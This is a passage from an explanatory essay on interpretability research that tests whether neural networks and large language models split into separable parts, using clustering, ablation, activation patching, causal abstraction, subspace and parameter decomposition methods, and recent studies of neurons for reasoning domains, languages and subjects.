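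$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36.$$

If we put all six nodes in one group, $Q$ is 0. If we move one of the two linking nodes into the other triangle's group, $Q$ is 0.12.

Filan and colleagues applied a related score, the normalised cut (n-cut), to trained networks in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). The n-cut is the sum, over all groups, of the weight of the edges leaving a group divided by the total weight of the edge ends at its nodes. A lower score means a cleaner division. The two triangles have an n-cut of $1/7 + 1/7$, or about 0.29. If a walker has been following edges at random for a long time and is now in one triangle, 1/7 is also the chance that it leaves that triangle at the next step.

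Filan and colleagues found the groups by computing the slowest patterns of such a random walk and putting neurons with similar values together. This is Simon's argument in reverse. In his building, the slow patterns give every cubicle in a room nearly the same value, so someone who saw only the patterns could work out where the walls are. The walk is a device for analysing the graph, and its speed is unrelated to how fast the network's own activations change.

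Even a random graph can be divided in a way that looks fairly good, so the score needs a baseline. Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups, then shuffled the weights within each layer to make 50 comparison networks and clustered those too. Trained networks were usually more clusterable than networks with random starting weights, and often more clusterable than their own shuffled versions. Hod and colleagues compared clusters with random groups of neurons and found that clustering by weights alone could identify groups that mattered to performance and responded to related features of the input.

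To find the part of a trained network that performs a given function, Csordás and colleagues (2020) froze the network's weights and learned a mask that kept only those needed for that function. Common networks tended not to reuse a subnetwork when the same operation came up in another context, so even a network with specialised parts may contain several copies of the same operation.

The weight graph can also change when the network's behaviour does not. For a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero, multiplying the incoming weights and constant term by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output of the network unchanged. But the neuron's incoming edges are now much stronger and its outgoing edges much weaker, so it may move to a different cluster. The graph also leaves out the input, which determines whether a large weight has any effect. Clusters are therefore useful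 candidates for further tests, but weak evidence that a part is separate.

### Recording what a part responds to

A researcher can run the network and see which inputs activate a part. Yang and colleagues (2019) did this for recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks at once. For each neuron and each pair of tasks, they computed the fractional task variance,

$$\mathrm{FTV} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_A - \mathrm{Var}_B}{\mathrm{Var}_A + \mathrm{Var}_B},$$

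where $\mathrm{Var}_A$ is the variance of the neuron's activation across trials of task A. A value of 1 means that the neuron's activation varies only in task A, and $-1$ that it varies only in task B.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) repeated the analysis on networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 tasks. They counted a neuron as specialised when its variance in one task was more than three times its variance in the other (a value above 0.5 or below $-0.5$). The Anti task requires a response in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the DM1 task requires the network to report the stronger of two stimuli. Between these two tasks, 74% of neurons were specialised in networks with the softplus activation function, a smoothed version of replacing negative sums with zero. Only 30% were specialised in networks with tanh, an S-shaped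 curve between $-1$ and 1. Yang and colleagues had seen the same contrast and concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure.

But a neuron can respond to something even if the network doesn't use that response. Saha and colleagues show this with a task devised by Mante and colleagues, in which a network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour and must report whichever one a context signal indicates. In ten trained networks, they found a direction in the activations that tracked the motion evidence (explaining 77% of the variance) and a nearly perpendicular one that tracked colour about as well. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the decisions depended little on either one.

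Researchers disagree about how many neurons in language models have a single meaning. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that most of them do. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, his 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, he judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives a preliminary figure of about 90% for Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model. That figure counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as "neuron poles".

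Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison. The model, the tools and the thing counted all changed. The definition of a single-meaning neuron matters more than sampling error, which is only about four points either way on the 70% for a random sample of 500. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. He also worries that neurons may do something in combination that nobody would guess from studying each one. That second objection would hold even if every neuron had a clear meaning, because neurons with clear meanings can still be strongly coupled.

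### Removing a part

Researchers can ablate part of a network, by removing its activity or replacing it with something uninformative, and see what the network can no longer do. If the ablation ruins task A and barely affects task B, the part may serve task A, but A may also just be the harder task, which any damage would harm first. Finding a second part whose removal harms B and spares A rules out this explanation. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and neuropsychologists have long used the same reasoning with patients who have damage to different areas of the brain.

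Saha and colleagues score double dissociations with an index,

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{sel}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{col}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{col}}),\ 0\big).$$

The $\Delta^{\mathrm{sel}}$ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that each ablation is meant to harm, and the $\Delta^{\mathrm{col}}$ are the drops on the tasks it should spare. The index compares the smaller of the intended drops with the larger of the unintended ones. The average drops for the motion and colour networks, where the parts are groups of directions, are an example.

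| What they removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| The motion part | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| The colour part | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is $0.314 - 0.036$, or about 0.28. Although the scale runs to 1, the index can hardly exceed 0.37 here, because each decision has only two possible answers and guessing is right half the time. Without the motion part, the networks are practically guessing about motion.

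The last row of the table shows that removing everything outside the two parts lowers scores on both tasks by about 15 points, so neither part works properly without the rest of the network. A double dissociation tests the two parts only against each other, so it doesn't establish that either one meets Simon's condition, which concerns a part's coupling to all other parts.

Ablation results can also be misleading. If a component never outputs zero in normal use, setting it to zero may cause errors that reflect the unusual value rather than the missing information. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value on another input, reduces this problem. Some networks also compensate for a missing component, so a part that normally contributes a lot can look unimportant. Even when neither problem occurs, ablation shows only that the network needs the part, not how much of the part's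 internal detail the other parts respond to.

### Replacing a part with a summary

Simon's second proposition was that each part eventually affects the others only through an aggregate. He was not writing about neural networks, but the proposition suggests a way to test one. We choose a summary that contains far fewer numbers than the part's full output. We then find two inputs for which the part's outputs differ in detail but have the same summary, and run the network on the first input with the part's output from the second. If the part affects the rest of the network only through the summary, the network's behaviour should not change. We should also swap in outputs with a different summary and check that the behaviour changes as predicted, because any summary would pass the first check if the part had no effect on the rest of the network.

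Suppose a part has three neurons, with activations of 1, 5 and 3 on one input and 4, 2 and 3 on another. The mean is 3 both times. A later neuron that multiplies each activation by 0.5 and adds the results receives 4.5 both times, so the difference between the activations doesn't affect it. A later neuron with weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 receives 3.3 from the first input and 5.1 from the second, so the mean is a bad summary for this neuron. Its weighted sum would be a perfect one. Any single neuron has a one-number summary of this kind, but if a hundred neurons read from the part with different weights, a summary that works for all of them may need as many numbers as the part has neurons. The informative result is therefore the smallest number of values that is enough for every neuron that reads from the part.

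In a recurrent network, a researcher can let the part settle before making the swap. A transformer's forward pass may end before the part settles. If it does, the Simon-Ando theorem gives no reason to expect that a summary that works in one case will work for other models or inputs.

Among widely used methods, activation patching comes closest to testing whether a part can be studied on its own. A researcher runs a network on two prompts, copies a component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. If the prompts ask for the capitals of France and Italy, and copying one vector changes the answer from Paris to Rome, then that vector carries information about the country. Researchers usually copy the whole activation, so the result shows that the part transmits something important, but it doesn't show that a short summary of the activation would have the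 same effect.

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, comes closer. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. For a network that adds three numbers, the model might first compute $s = a + b$ and then $s + c$. The researcher then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activation of the part matched to $s$ with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. The model predicts an output of $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$. An activation from a run on 2, 7 and 6 should also give 12, because $s$ is again 9, even if the part's neurons are in a quite different state. If the network's output matches the model's prediction on many such swaps, the rest of the network uses the part as a single number.

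Causal abstraction is very close to the test that Simon's argument calls for, but it usually checks only the network's final output. A part could pass the test even if it sends details that affect other parts, as long as those effects don't change the answer on the tested inputs. Causal abstraction also requires a good guess about what the part computes, which researchers seldom have for large models.

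### Neurons may be the wrong parts

All of these tests need a candidate part, and the obvious candidates are groups of neurons. Saha and colleagues argue that testing groups of neurons has made networks look less modular than they are. Suppose one neuron's activation is $m + c$ and another's is $m - c$, where $m$ is the evidence about motion and $c$ the evidence about colour. Each neuron responds to both kinds of evidence, and removing either neuron harms both tasks. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one coordinate depends only on $m$ and the other only on $c$, and we can set either coordinate to zero without changing the other.

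Rotating the axes can separate two quantities when they lie along perpendicular directions. If the neurons carry $m + c$ and $c$, the directions are 45 degrees apart and no rotation separates them. Skewed coordinates do, because the first neuron minus the second is $m$ and the second alone is $c$. The map to these coordinates stretches some directions more than others, and its condition number is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. A rotation has a condition number of 1, while this map's is about 2.6. If the neurons carried $m + c$ and $0.01c$, the condition number would be about 200, and a tiny error in the activations could become a large error in the coordinates. Saha and colleagues therefore limit the condition number.

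This gives three levels of modularity. A network is modular at the strictest level if regrouping its neurons is enough to separate two functions. The next level allows any rotation, and the loosest allows any linear map within the limit. Each level includes the stricter ones, so the strictest level at which ablation succeeds describes how the network has laid out the two functions.

For the recurrent networks, they trained a map together with two simple readouts. One block of coordinates had to contain enough information for the first task, and another block enough for the second. The remaining coordinates formed a residual. They then ran the network on 500 new trials of each task while setting one block to zero at every time step. These are the indices for Anti and DM1, the tasks that share no computation.

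| How they chose the parts | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons, ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best regrouping of neurons | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks divide well at every level. In the tanh networks, ablating neurons causes at least as much collateral damage as intended damage, so the index is zero, but a rotation reveals two parts that can each be ablated with fairly little collateral damage. An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that pointed at random would still be right about one time in five. The index could therefore hardly exceed 0.8, which means the values are closer to the maximum than they look.

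The exact figures call for some caution. For the linear map, Saha and colleagues report the highest values across all the block sizes and condition-number limits they tried. During training, they also kept the version of each map that scored best on a rough proxy for the index. In the softplus networks, the linear map scored slightly below the rotation even though it has more freedom, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. The gap between 0.08 and 0.37 is much too large to dismiss that way.

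Other pairs of tasks showed almost no separation. DlyDM1 is the same comparison as DM1 with a delay between the stimuli, and for that pair the best index was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. The results were almost the same for CtxDM1, which adds a cue about which stimuli to attend to. So even the softplus networks don't have a separate module for each of the eleven tasks. They seem to share machinery between tasks that need the same computation, and a researcher would have to study that machinery with all of those tasks in mind.

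The networks trained on motion and colour fit neither pattern, because motion and colour are separable in them only in skewed coordinates. Neuron groups and rotations gave an index near zero at every block size from 2 to 50 dimensions, but a linear map gave 0.28 with 15 dimensions for each part.

Saha and colleagues say in their abstract that functions in vision and language models also "dissociate under subspace ablation", but according to their methods they ran ablations only on the recurrent networks. For the other models, they looked at which examples lie close together. In the vision experiments, they rendered photographs in many artistic styles and learned one block of coordinates for content and one for style. With a linear map, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block of Swin-Base, an image transformer, shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content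 block did. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. With a rotation the ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and with a regrouping of neurons they were close to 1, which means no separation. The method failed on ResNets, an older family of image networks, where even the linear map left both ratios below 1.3.

For the language models, one block was meant to represent grammar and the other meaning. The test was whether each block could match a sentence to others with the same grammatical template or to a paraphrase. In GPT-2 XL, regrouping neurons did not make the block meant for each task better at it than the other block. With a linear map, the meaning block found the grammatical match only about 5% as often as the grammar block did.

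These are good results, but they belong with the tests of what a part responds to. They show that the models store the two kinds of information along separable directions, without showing that object recognition would stay intact if the style directions were removed. Saha and colleagues list this kind of experiment as a next step. The motion and colour networks give a reason to wait for its results, because those networks could do without the single directions that best tracked the evidence. The same reservation applies to Saha and colleagues' comparison with brain scans, in which the style block better predicted activity in early visual areas and the content block better predicted activity in higher ones.

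### Could the search create the separation it finds?

A linear map on 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so a long enough search might seem able to find separate parts in anything. After all, the right combinations of temperatures made the two-room building look perfectly modular even without its wall.

Testing the maps on new trials rules out only the simplest problem, that a map has memorised its training trials. Saha and colleagues' other controls are more informative. For each of the ten motion and colour networks, they made 100 random maps with the same stretching factors as the learned one. The learned maps averaged an index of 0.261 in this comparison, and the random ones averaged 0.0009. New maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin-Base likewise brought the ratios down to about 1.

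These controls show that flexibility alone doesn't produce a double dissociation. But shuffled labels may be too easy a test, because no part of the network computes random answers. Real functions that overlap are a harder test, and the best evidence there comes from the failed pairs of cognitive tasks. The search separated Anti from DM1, but with the same freedom and the same kind of training signal it couldn't separate DM1 from its variants. In a similar experiment with stylised images of digits, the search separated content from style, but not content from the digit's identity, which the content already determines.

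So the search probably finds structure that the networks really have, at least in the recurrent ones, where ablation confirms it. But the limit on the map is looser than ideal. Some of the maps for Swin-Base had condition numbers of around 10,000, which means they shrank some directions to almost nothing compared with others. Most condition numbers were far lower, and the separation didn't depend on the extreme maps. Still, the looser the limit, the less we can infer about the network's own organisation from a successful separation, so studies of this kind should report the condition number next to the index.

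### Taking weights as the parts

A direction in the activations describes what a network represents at some point, but the weights do the computing. Parameter decomposition therefore takes portions of the weights as the parts. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where each term reads one direction of the input, $v_c$, and writes one direction of the output, $u_c$. A part in this sense can involve every neuron in two layers, and the parts can outnumber the rows and columns of the matrix.

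The difficulty is that a matrix is a sum of such terms in endlessly many ways. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inputs may give us a reason to prefer one answer, though the matrix alone does not. If the network receives only inputs like $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each input needs just one term from the first pair but both terms from the second. If the inputs are like $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the reverse is true.

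*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition, which has three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should use as few parts as possible to process each input (minimality), and each part should contain as little machinery as possible (simplicity). Without simplicity, a single part containing the whole network would meet the other two requirements. To enforce minimality, the method estimates how much each part contributed to an output, reruns the network with only the few that contributed most, and adjusts the parts so that those few reproduce the original behaviour.

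In that version every part was as large as the network itself, so the method needed too much compute for all but toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used the small one-direction terms above and scaled the method up somewhat. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at Goodfire and its collaborators, decomposed a whole language model for the first time, except for the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters.

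Bushnaq and colleagues' main addition is a stricter ablation test, which they build into the search. Suppose two parts push an output by $+5$ and $-5$. Removing both changes nothing, so testing only that removal would suggest that both are unnecessary, although removing either one alone shifts the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the parts judged unnecessary for an input be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. Since they can't try every combination, they use an optimiser to look for the removals that change the output most, and train the parts so that even these removals have little effect.

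The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which a token needed 205 on average. With only the parts judged necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. That is a considerable loss, although with all the parts kept, the model matched the original at 82% of its training. The decomposition held up fairly well against about 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations, but after 160 steps the outputs no longer resembled the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. Still, the parts are independent only in the sense that a moderately thorough search finds no exception. The parts in attention layers also typically spanned several attention heads, the separate units into which engineers divide such a layer, which suggests that heads are not the natural parts either.

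When Bushnaq and colleagues announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they called their method "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In the first published attempt to do so, *Weights Read and Write Features*, it had poor results on two of three larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the method to one matrix from each model, then asked an AI judge to pick the odd one out of five text examples, four of which activated the same part. Guessing would score 0.20. The method scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, but 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B.

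Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. It links each part to one feature of the network's activations and trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which gives a more direct signal than the output of the whole model. Qwen-3-8B is the largest model in this line of work so far, but they decomposed only one of its matrices. GPT-2 small, with 72 matrices and 442,368 parts, is the only model they decomposed throughout.

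They ran the comparison themselves, so a rival group might get better results from the older method. They also dropped the requirement that unnecessary parts be removable in any combination, because including it gave mixed or worse scores. This made the parts easier to read, but the training no longer guards against pairs of parts that cancel each other out. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the parts most closely tied to a chosen feature was 6.7 times better targeted than removing random ones. But the chosen feature changed only about 5% as much as the other features did, so these parts are still far from separate.

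Neither method tests whether the parts that an input needs are weakly coupled, and the 205 parts that process a token could all depend on one another. Cao and colleagues do score links between parts. For two parts in sequence, the score is the average amount that the earlier part writes while the later one is active, multiplied by how well the direction the earlier part writes matches the direction the later one reads. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the score links a part that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox to a later one that responds to news in general.

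They use the score to find individual links to check, but a full table of the scores would be the closest thing yet to the matrix of heat flows in Simon's building. For GPT-2 small, the table would have nearly 200 billion entries, though many pairs of parts have no direct connection. If the large entries fell into blocks, those blocks would be good candidates for separate study. Researchers would still need to test the blocks by ablation, because positive and negative effects can cancel in an average and make a strong link look weak.

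## Do large language models divide into separable parts?

Two studies used ablation to look for separable groups of neurons in language models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning use largely different neurons. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found separate neurons for different languages and for computer code, but not for different school subjects. Both results can hold, despite seeming to conflict, because the studies used different models, methods and tasks.

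### Finding the neurons that matter for a task

Activation patching can measure how much a task depends on one neuron, but it requires a separate run for each neuron. Han and colleagues studied models with 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons in their feed-forward layers, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the neurons at once.

The method starts from pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and records each neuron's activation at the last token before the answer. The next step is to compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, the model's preference for "are" over "is". The gradient is the change in this preference per unit of change in each activation. Neuron $i$ then gets the score

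$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i},$$

where the two $z_i$ are its activations on the two prompts.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and the gradient is 0.4. Its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, which estimates how much the preference for "are" would fall if the neuron had its "key" value instead. If the gradient were zero, the score would be zero too, because the neuron would respond to the difference between singular and plural without affecting the verb. Han and colleagues summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

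The estimate treats the preference as a linear function of each activation. This is only roughly true, so the researchers also tested the chosen neurons by ablation. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much the task depends on it. Attribution patching therefore finds neurons that carry the difference between two answers but misses those the model needs equally for both.

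### Four kinds of task in six large models

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks. Eight test language, such as grammatical agreement, and twenty test formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program prints. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether a hollow rubber duck floats or sinks, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, the analysis includes only pairs of prompts where the model answered both correctly.

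They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both top sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, so two tasks from one domain share about 23% of their top neurons, and two tasks from different domains share about 6%. Given only these overlaps, a clustering algorithm came close to recovering the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. But two random sets of this size would share only about 0.1% of their neurons, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

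The ablation test replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model ran on a second task. The replacement values came from the second task's alternative prompt. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. The results vary a good deal between domains.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss from the domain's own neurons | Loss its neurons cause in other domains | Loss from other domains' neurons |
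|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. If each domain counts equally, the average is about 19 points. Language separates most cleanly, since ablating its neurons barely affects the other domains and ablating their neurons barely affects language. Physical reasoning separates less well, with losses about four times as large within the domain as across domains. For social reasoning, the ablation results show the same pattern but aren't statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15), so the evidence for a separate social part comes mainly from the overlaps.

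The effect also depends on the replacement values. Activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero or to their average. The formal reasoning score then fell by 6 to 8 points instead of 33, and the physical reasoning score by 2 to 4 points instead of 15. This suggests that the model can mostly do without the chosen neurons, although misleading values in them lower its scores much more.

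The misleading values also complicate comparisons across domains. Suppose a language neuron responds to whether a noun is singular or plural. "Rubber duck" and "iron chain" are both singular, so the neuron has nearly the same activation on both physical prompts, and swapping one value for the other does almost nothing. This alone could explain the small cross-domain losses. But the gap between within-domain and cross-domain losses remained when Han and colleagues set the neurons to zero. Zeroing language neurons lowered performance on other language tasks by 8.5 points and on tasks in other domains by 0.7.

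The separation also weakens when the groups are larger. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them. Some of this weakening is inevitable, because larger sets drawn from the same neurons must overlap more. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% of neurons for one task lowered scores by 43 points on other tasks in its domain and by nearly 17 points on tasks in other domains. A small core of neurons is fairly specific to each domain, but the group becomes less specific as it grows to include less important neurons.

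### Could the prompts explain the four groups?

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so a model could group them by topic without doing the reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, which handles the language tasks about as well as the large models but almost never gets both prompts of a reasoning pair right. Within-domain overlap was still 2.7 times cross-domain overlap, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. The three kinds of reasoning did not form separate groups.

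This control rules out the simplest concern, that the prompts and the method would produce the four groups in any model, but it is less informative about other concerns. GPT-2 usually ranked the same continuation higher for both prompts in a pair, so there was little difference for attribution patching to trace. It also has only about 37,000 feed-forward neurons, so 0.1% of them is about 37.

A second control groups the tasks by how similar their prompts' sentences are. These groups match the four domains with a score of 0.39, half the score for groups based on neuron overlap. Two tasks in the same domain also share more neurons than their sentence similarity predicts. But this excess is only about a third as large as with cruder measures, such as counting shared words, so a better measure of similarity might reduce it further. Prompt format could also raise the overlap within physical reasoning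 and between physical and social reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two solved examples, and three of the social tasks also use two solved examples.

### School subjects and languages in three small models

Armstrong and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They chose neurons by activity instead of by estimated effect. For each neuron, they computed the average size of its activation on each of four kinds of text, then divided each average by the sum of the four to get a share. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each kind. A neuron that averages 6 on code and 2, 1 and 1 on the others has a share of 60% for code. They counted a neuron as strongly selective if its share for one kind was above 60%.

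One study compared neurons' selectivity for four subject areas: quantitative subjects, biomedical subjects, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a selectivity above 60% for any area, and 99% were below 39%. Setting the 2% of neurons most selective for an area to zero lowered scores by an average of 12 to 18 points in that area and 3 to 8 points in the others, after subtracting the loss from zeroing a random 2%.

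Armstrong and colleagues describe this pattern as flat and say that the average loss on matching subjects is never more than 2.4 times the average loss on other subjects. But the ranges they report imply a higher ratio for at least one model. The model with the smallest average loss on other subjects, 3.1 points, must have lost at least 12.1 on the matching ones, a ratio of at least 3.9. Han and colleagues report a ratio of 3.9 for physical reasoning and count it as evidence of separation. Still, for three of the four subjects, the losses on the matching subject and on the others were similar, and removing the elementary science neurons harmed every subject. One unusual subject may therefore account for much of the gap between the averages.

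The same procedure gave very different results for English, Spanish, Chinese and code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons exceeded 60% selectivity. Removing the top 2% for one kind of text raised the prediction error on that text by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 nats, depending on the model. An increase of 1.8 nats cuts the probability of the correct next token to about a sixth of its previous value, and an increase of 3.4 nats cuts it to about a thirtieth. On the other three kinds of text, the error changed by 0.06 nats or less on average. Increases and decreases can cancel in that average, so the ratios in the abstract, up to 595 to 1, are weaker evidence of separation than they seem.

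Armstrong and colleagues give two figures for how concentrated this damage is. In their introduction, they report that removing 2% of neurons causes about 94% of the maximum damage across all the languages and models, but in their results they report an average of 72%. The 72% is the safer figure for the typical case, because the higher one fits their most extreme case, Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the same removal causes 92% to 95% of the maximum, depending on which maximum one uses.

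They also stress that the groups for different languages share almost no neurons, but this is weak evidence of separation. A neuron with a large share of its activity on Chinese can have only a small share on Spanish, so choosing neurons by share nearly guarantees that the groups will barely overlap. The groups for school subjects also barely overlap (at most 1.6%), yet ablating them showed no separation between subjects.

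Spanish and Chinese neurons lie mostly in the last layers, where the model forms its prediction of the next token. Removing the Chinese neurons may therefore impair the model's ability to write Chinese more than its ability to understand it, and a test of next-token prediction can't distinguish these two effects.

### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues then gave the damaged models 150 school mathematics problems in English. These are the percentages of correct answers.

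| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than removing random ones did. With 150 problems, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so differences of a few points mean little, such as the apparent improvement in the smallest model when random neurons were removed. The effect of the code neurons is too large and consistent to be noise. It also agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code tasks share many neurons. We can't tell from the scores whether the code neurons do arithmetic or something simpler that code and mathematics both need, such as handling digits and symbols.

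Removing the Chinese neurons from Llama-3.2-3B lowered its score by 10 points, compared with 13 for the English neurons. The 10-point drop is close to the largest that noise could produce. If the effect is real, neurons that hardly affect the prediction of English text still matter for solving problems in English.

### Why a subject can be decodable but not removable

A simple linear classifier identified which group of subjects a question came from, using the activations, with over 85% accuracy. A small calculation shows how the model can represent the subject this clearly without having neurons dedicated to it.

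Suppose that 400 neurons are each slightly more active on biology questions than on physics questions, by a tenth of one neuron's standard deviation, and that their random variations are independent. One neuron is then almost useless for telling the subjects apart. But if we add up all 400 activations, the difference between the subjects grows to 40 times one neuron's standard deviation, while the standard deviation of the sum is only 20 times one neuron's, because it grows with the square root of the number of neurons. The two subjects are now two standard deviations apart, and a cutoff halfway between them classifies 84% of questions correctly. Removing the 2% of neurons that differ most (eight neurons) barely changes the accuracy, and no single neuron is selective enough to pass a 60% threshold.

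As with the motion and colour directions in the previous section, the model may not use the information that the classifier picks up. But Armstrong and colleagues removed only individual neurons, so school subjects might still be separable along directions that run across many neurons, as the two tasks were in the tanh networks.

### Which difference between the studies matters?

The models differ in size by a factor of at least three and as much as eighty. The GPT-2 control suggests that separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning may appear only in models that reason well. Armstrong and colleagues found that removing language neurons did more damage in larger models, but their three models come from three different families, so something other than size could be responsible.

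The way of choosing neurons also differs. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 1 on both physical and social problems. On the physical ones, it is 2 when the object floats and 0 when it sinks, and the model uses this to answer. On the social ones, it varies just as much but has no effect on the answer. The neuron shows no preference when judged by average activity, but attribution would assign it to physical reasoning alone because it affects only those answers. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss neurons like this. They also cite work by Le and Li, who found that removing neurons chosen by how often they activate for a language had almost no language-specific effect, while removing neurons chosen by their estimated relevance had a much stronger one.

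School subjects are also less distinct than kinds of reasoning. A biology question and a history question may both require the model to recall a fact and match it to one of four options, whereas working out whether an object floats requires different reasoning from working out how a person feels. Armstrong and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which the separate parts arise from differences in the training text.

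Finally, Han and colleagues mostly changed 0.1% of the neurons to misleading values, while Armstrong and colleagues set 2% to zero. In Han and colleagues' data, zeroing neurons reduces the within-domain losses and changing larger groups spreads the damage to other domains, so both choices shrink the contrast between domains.

One experiment could distinguish between the three main explanations. Both studies include Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 32 and 72 billion, so researchers could vary the size within one family. They would run both sets of tasks on all three models, choose equally large groups of neurons by each method, and set those neurons to zero. The school subjects would need new pairs of questions in which a small change in wording changes the correct answer.

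| If the main cause is | the experiment should show that |
|---|---|
| Model size | School subjects separate in the two large models, whichever method chooses the neurons, but not in the small one |
| How researchers choose neurons | School subjects separate even in the small model when attribution patching chooses the neurons |
| What researchers compare | School subjects don't separate in any of the models, while kinds of reasoning do |

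The causes may well combine, which would make the results messier than this. A good first step would be to run attribution patching on school subjects in the 32-billion-parameter model, which would take little compute. If the subjects still didn't separate, neither model size nor the choice of neurons could explain the conflict.

### Modules found without naming the tasks first

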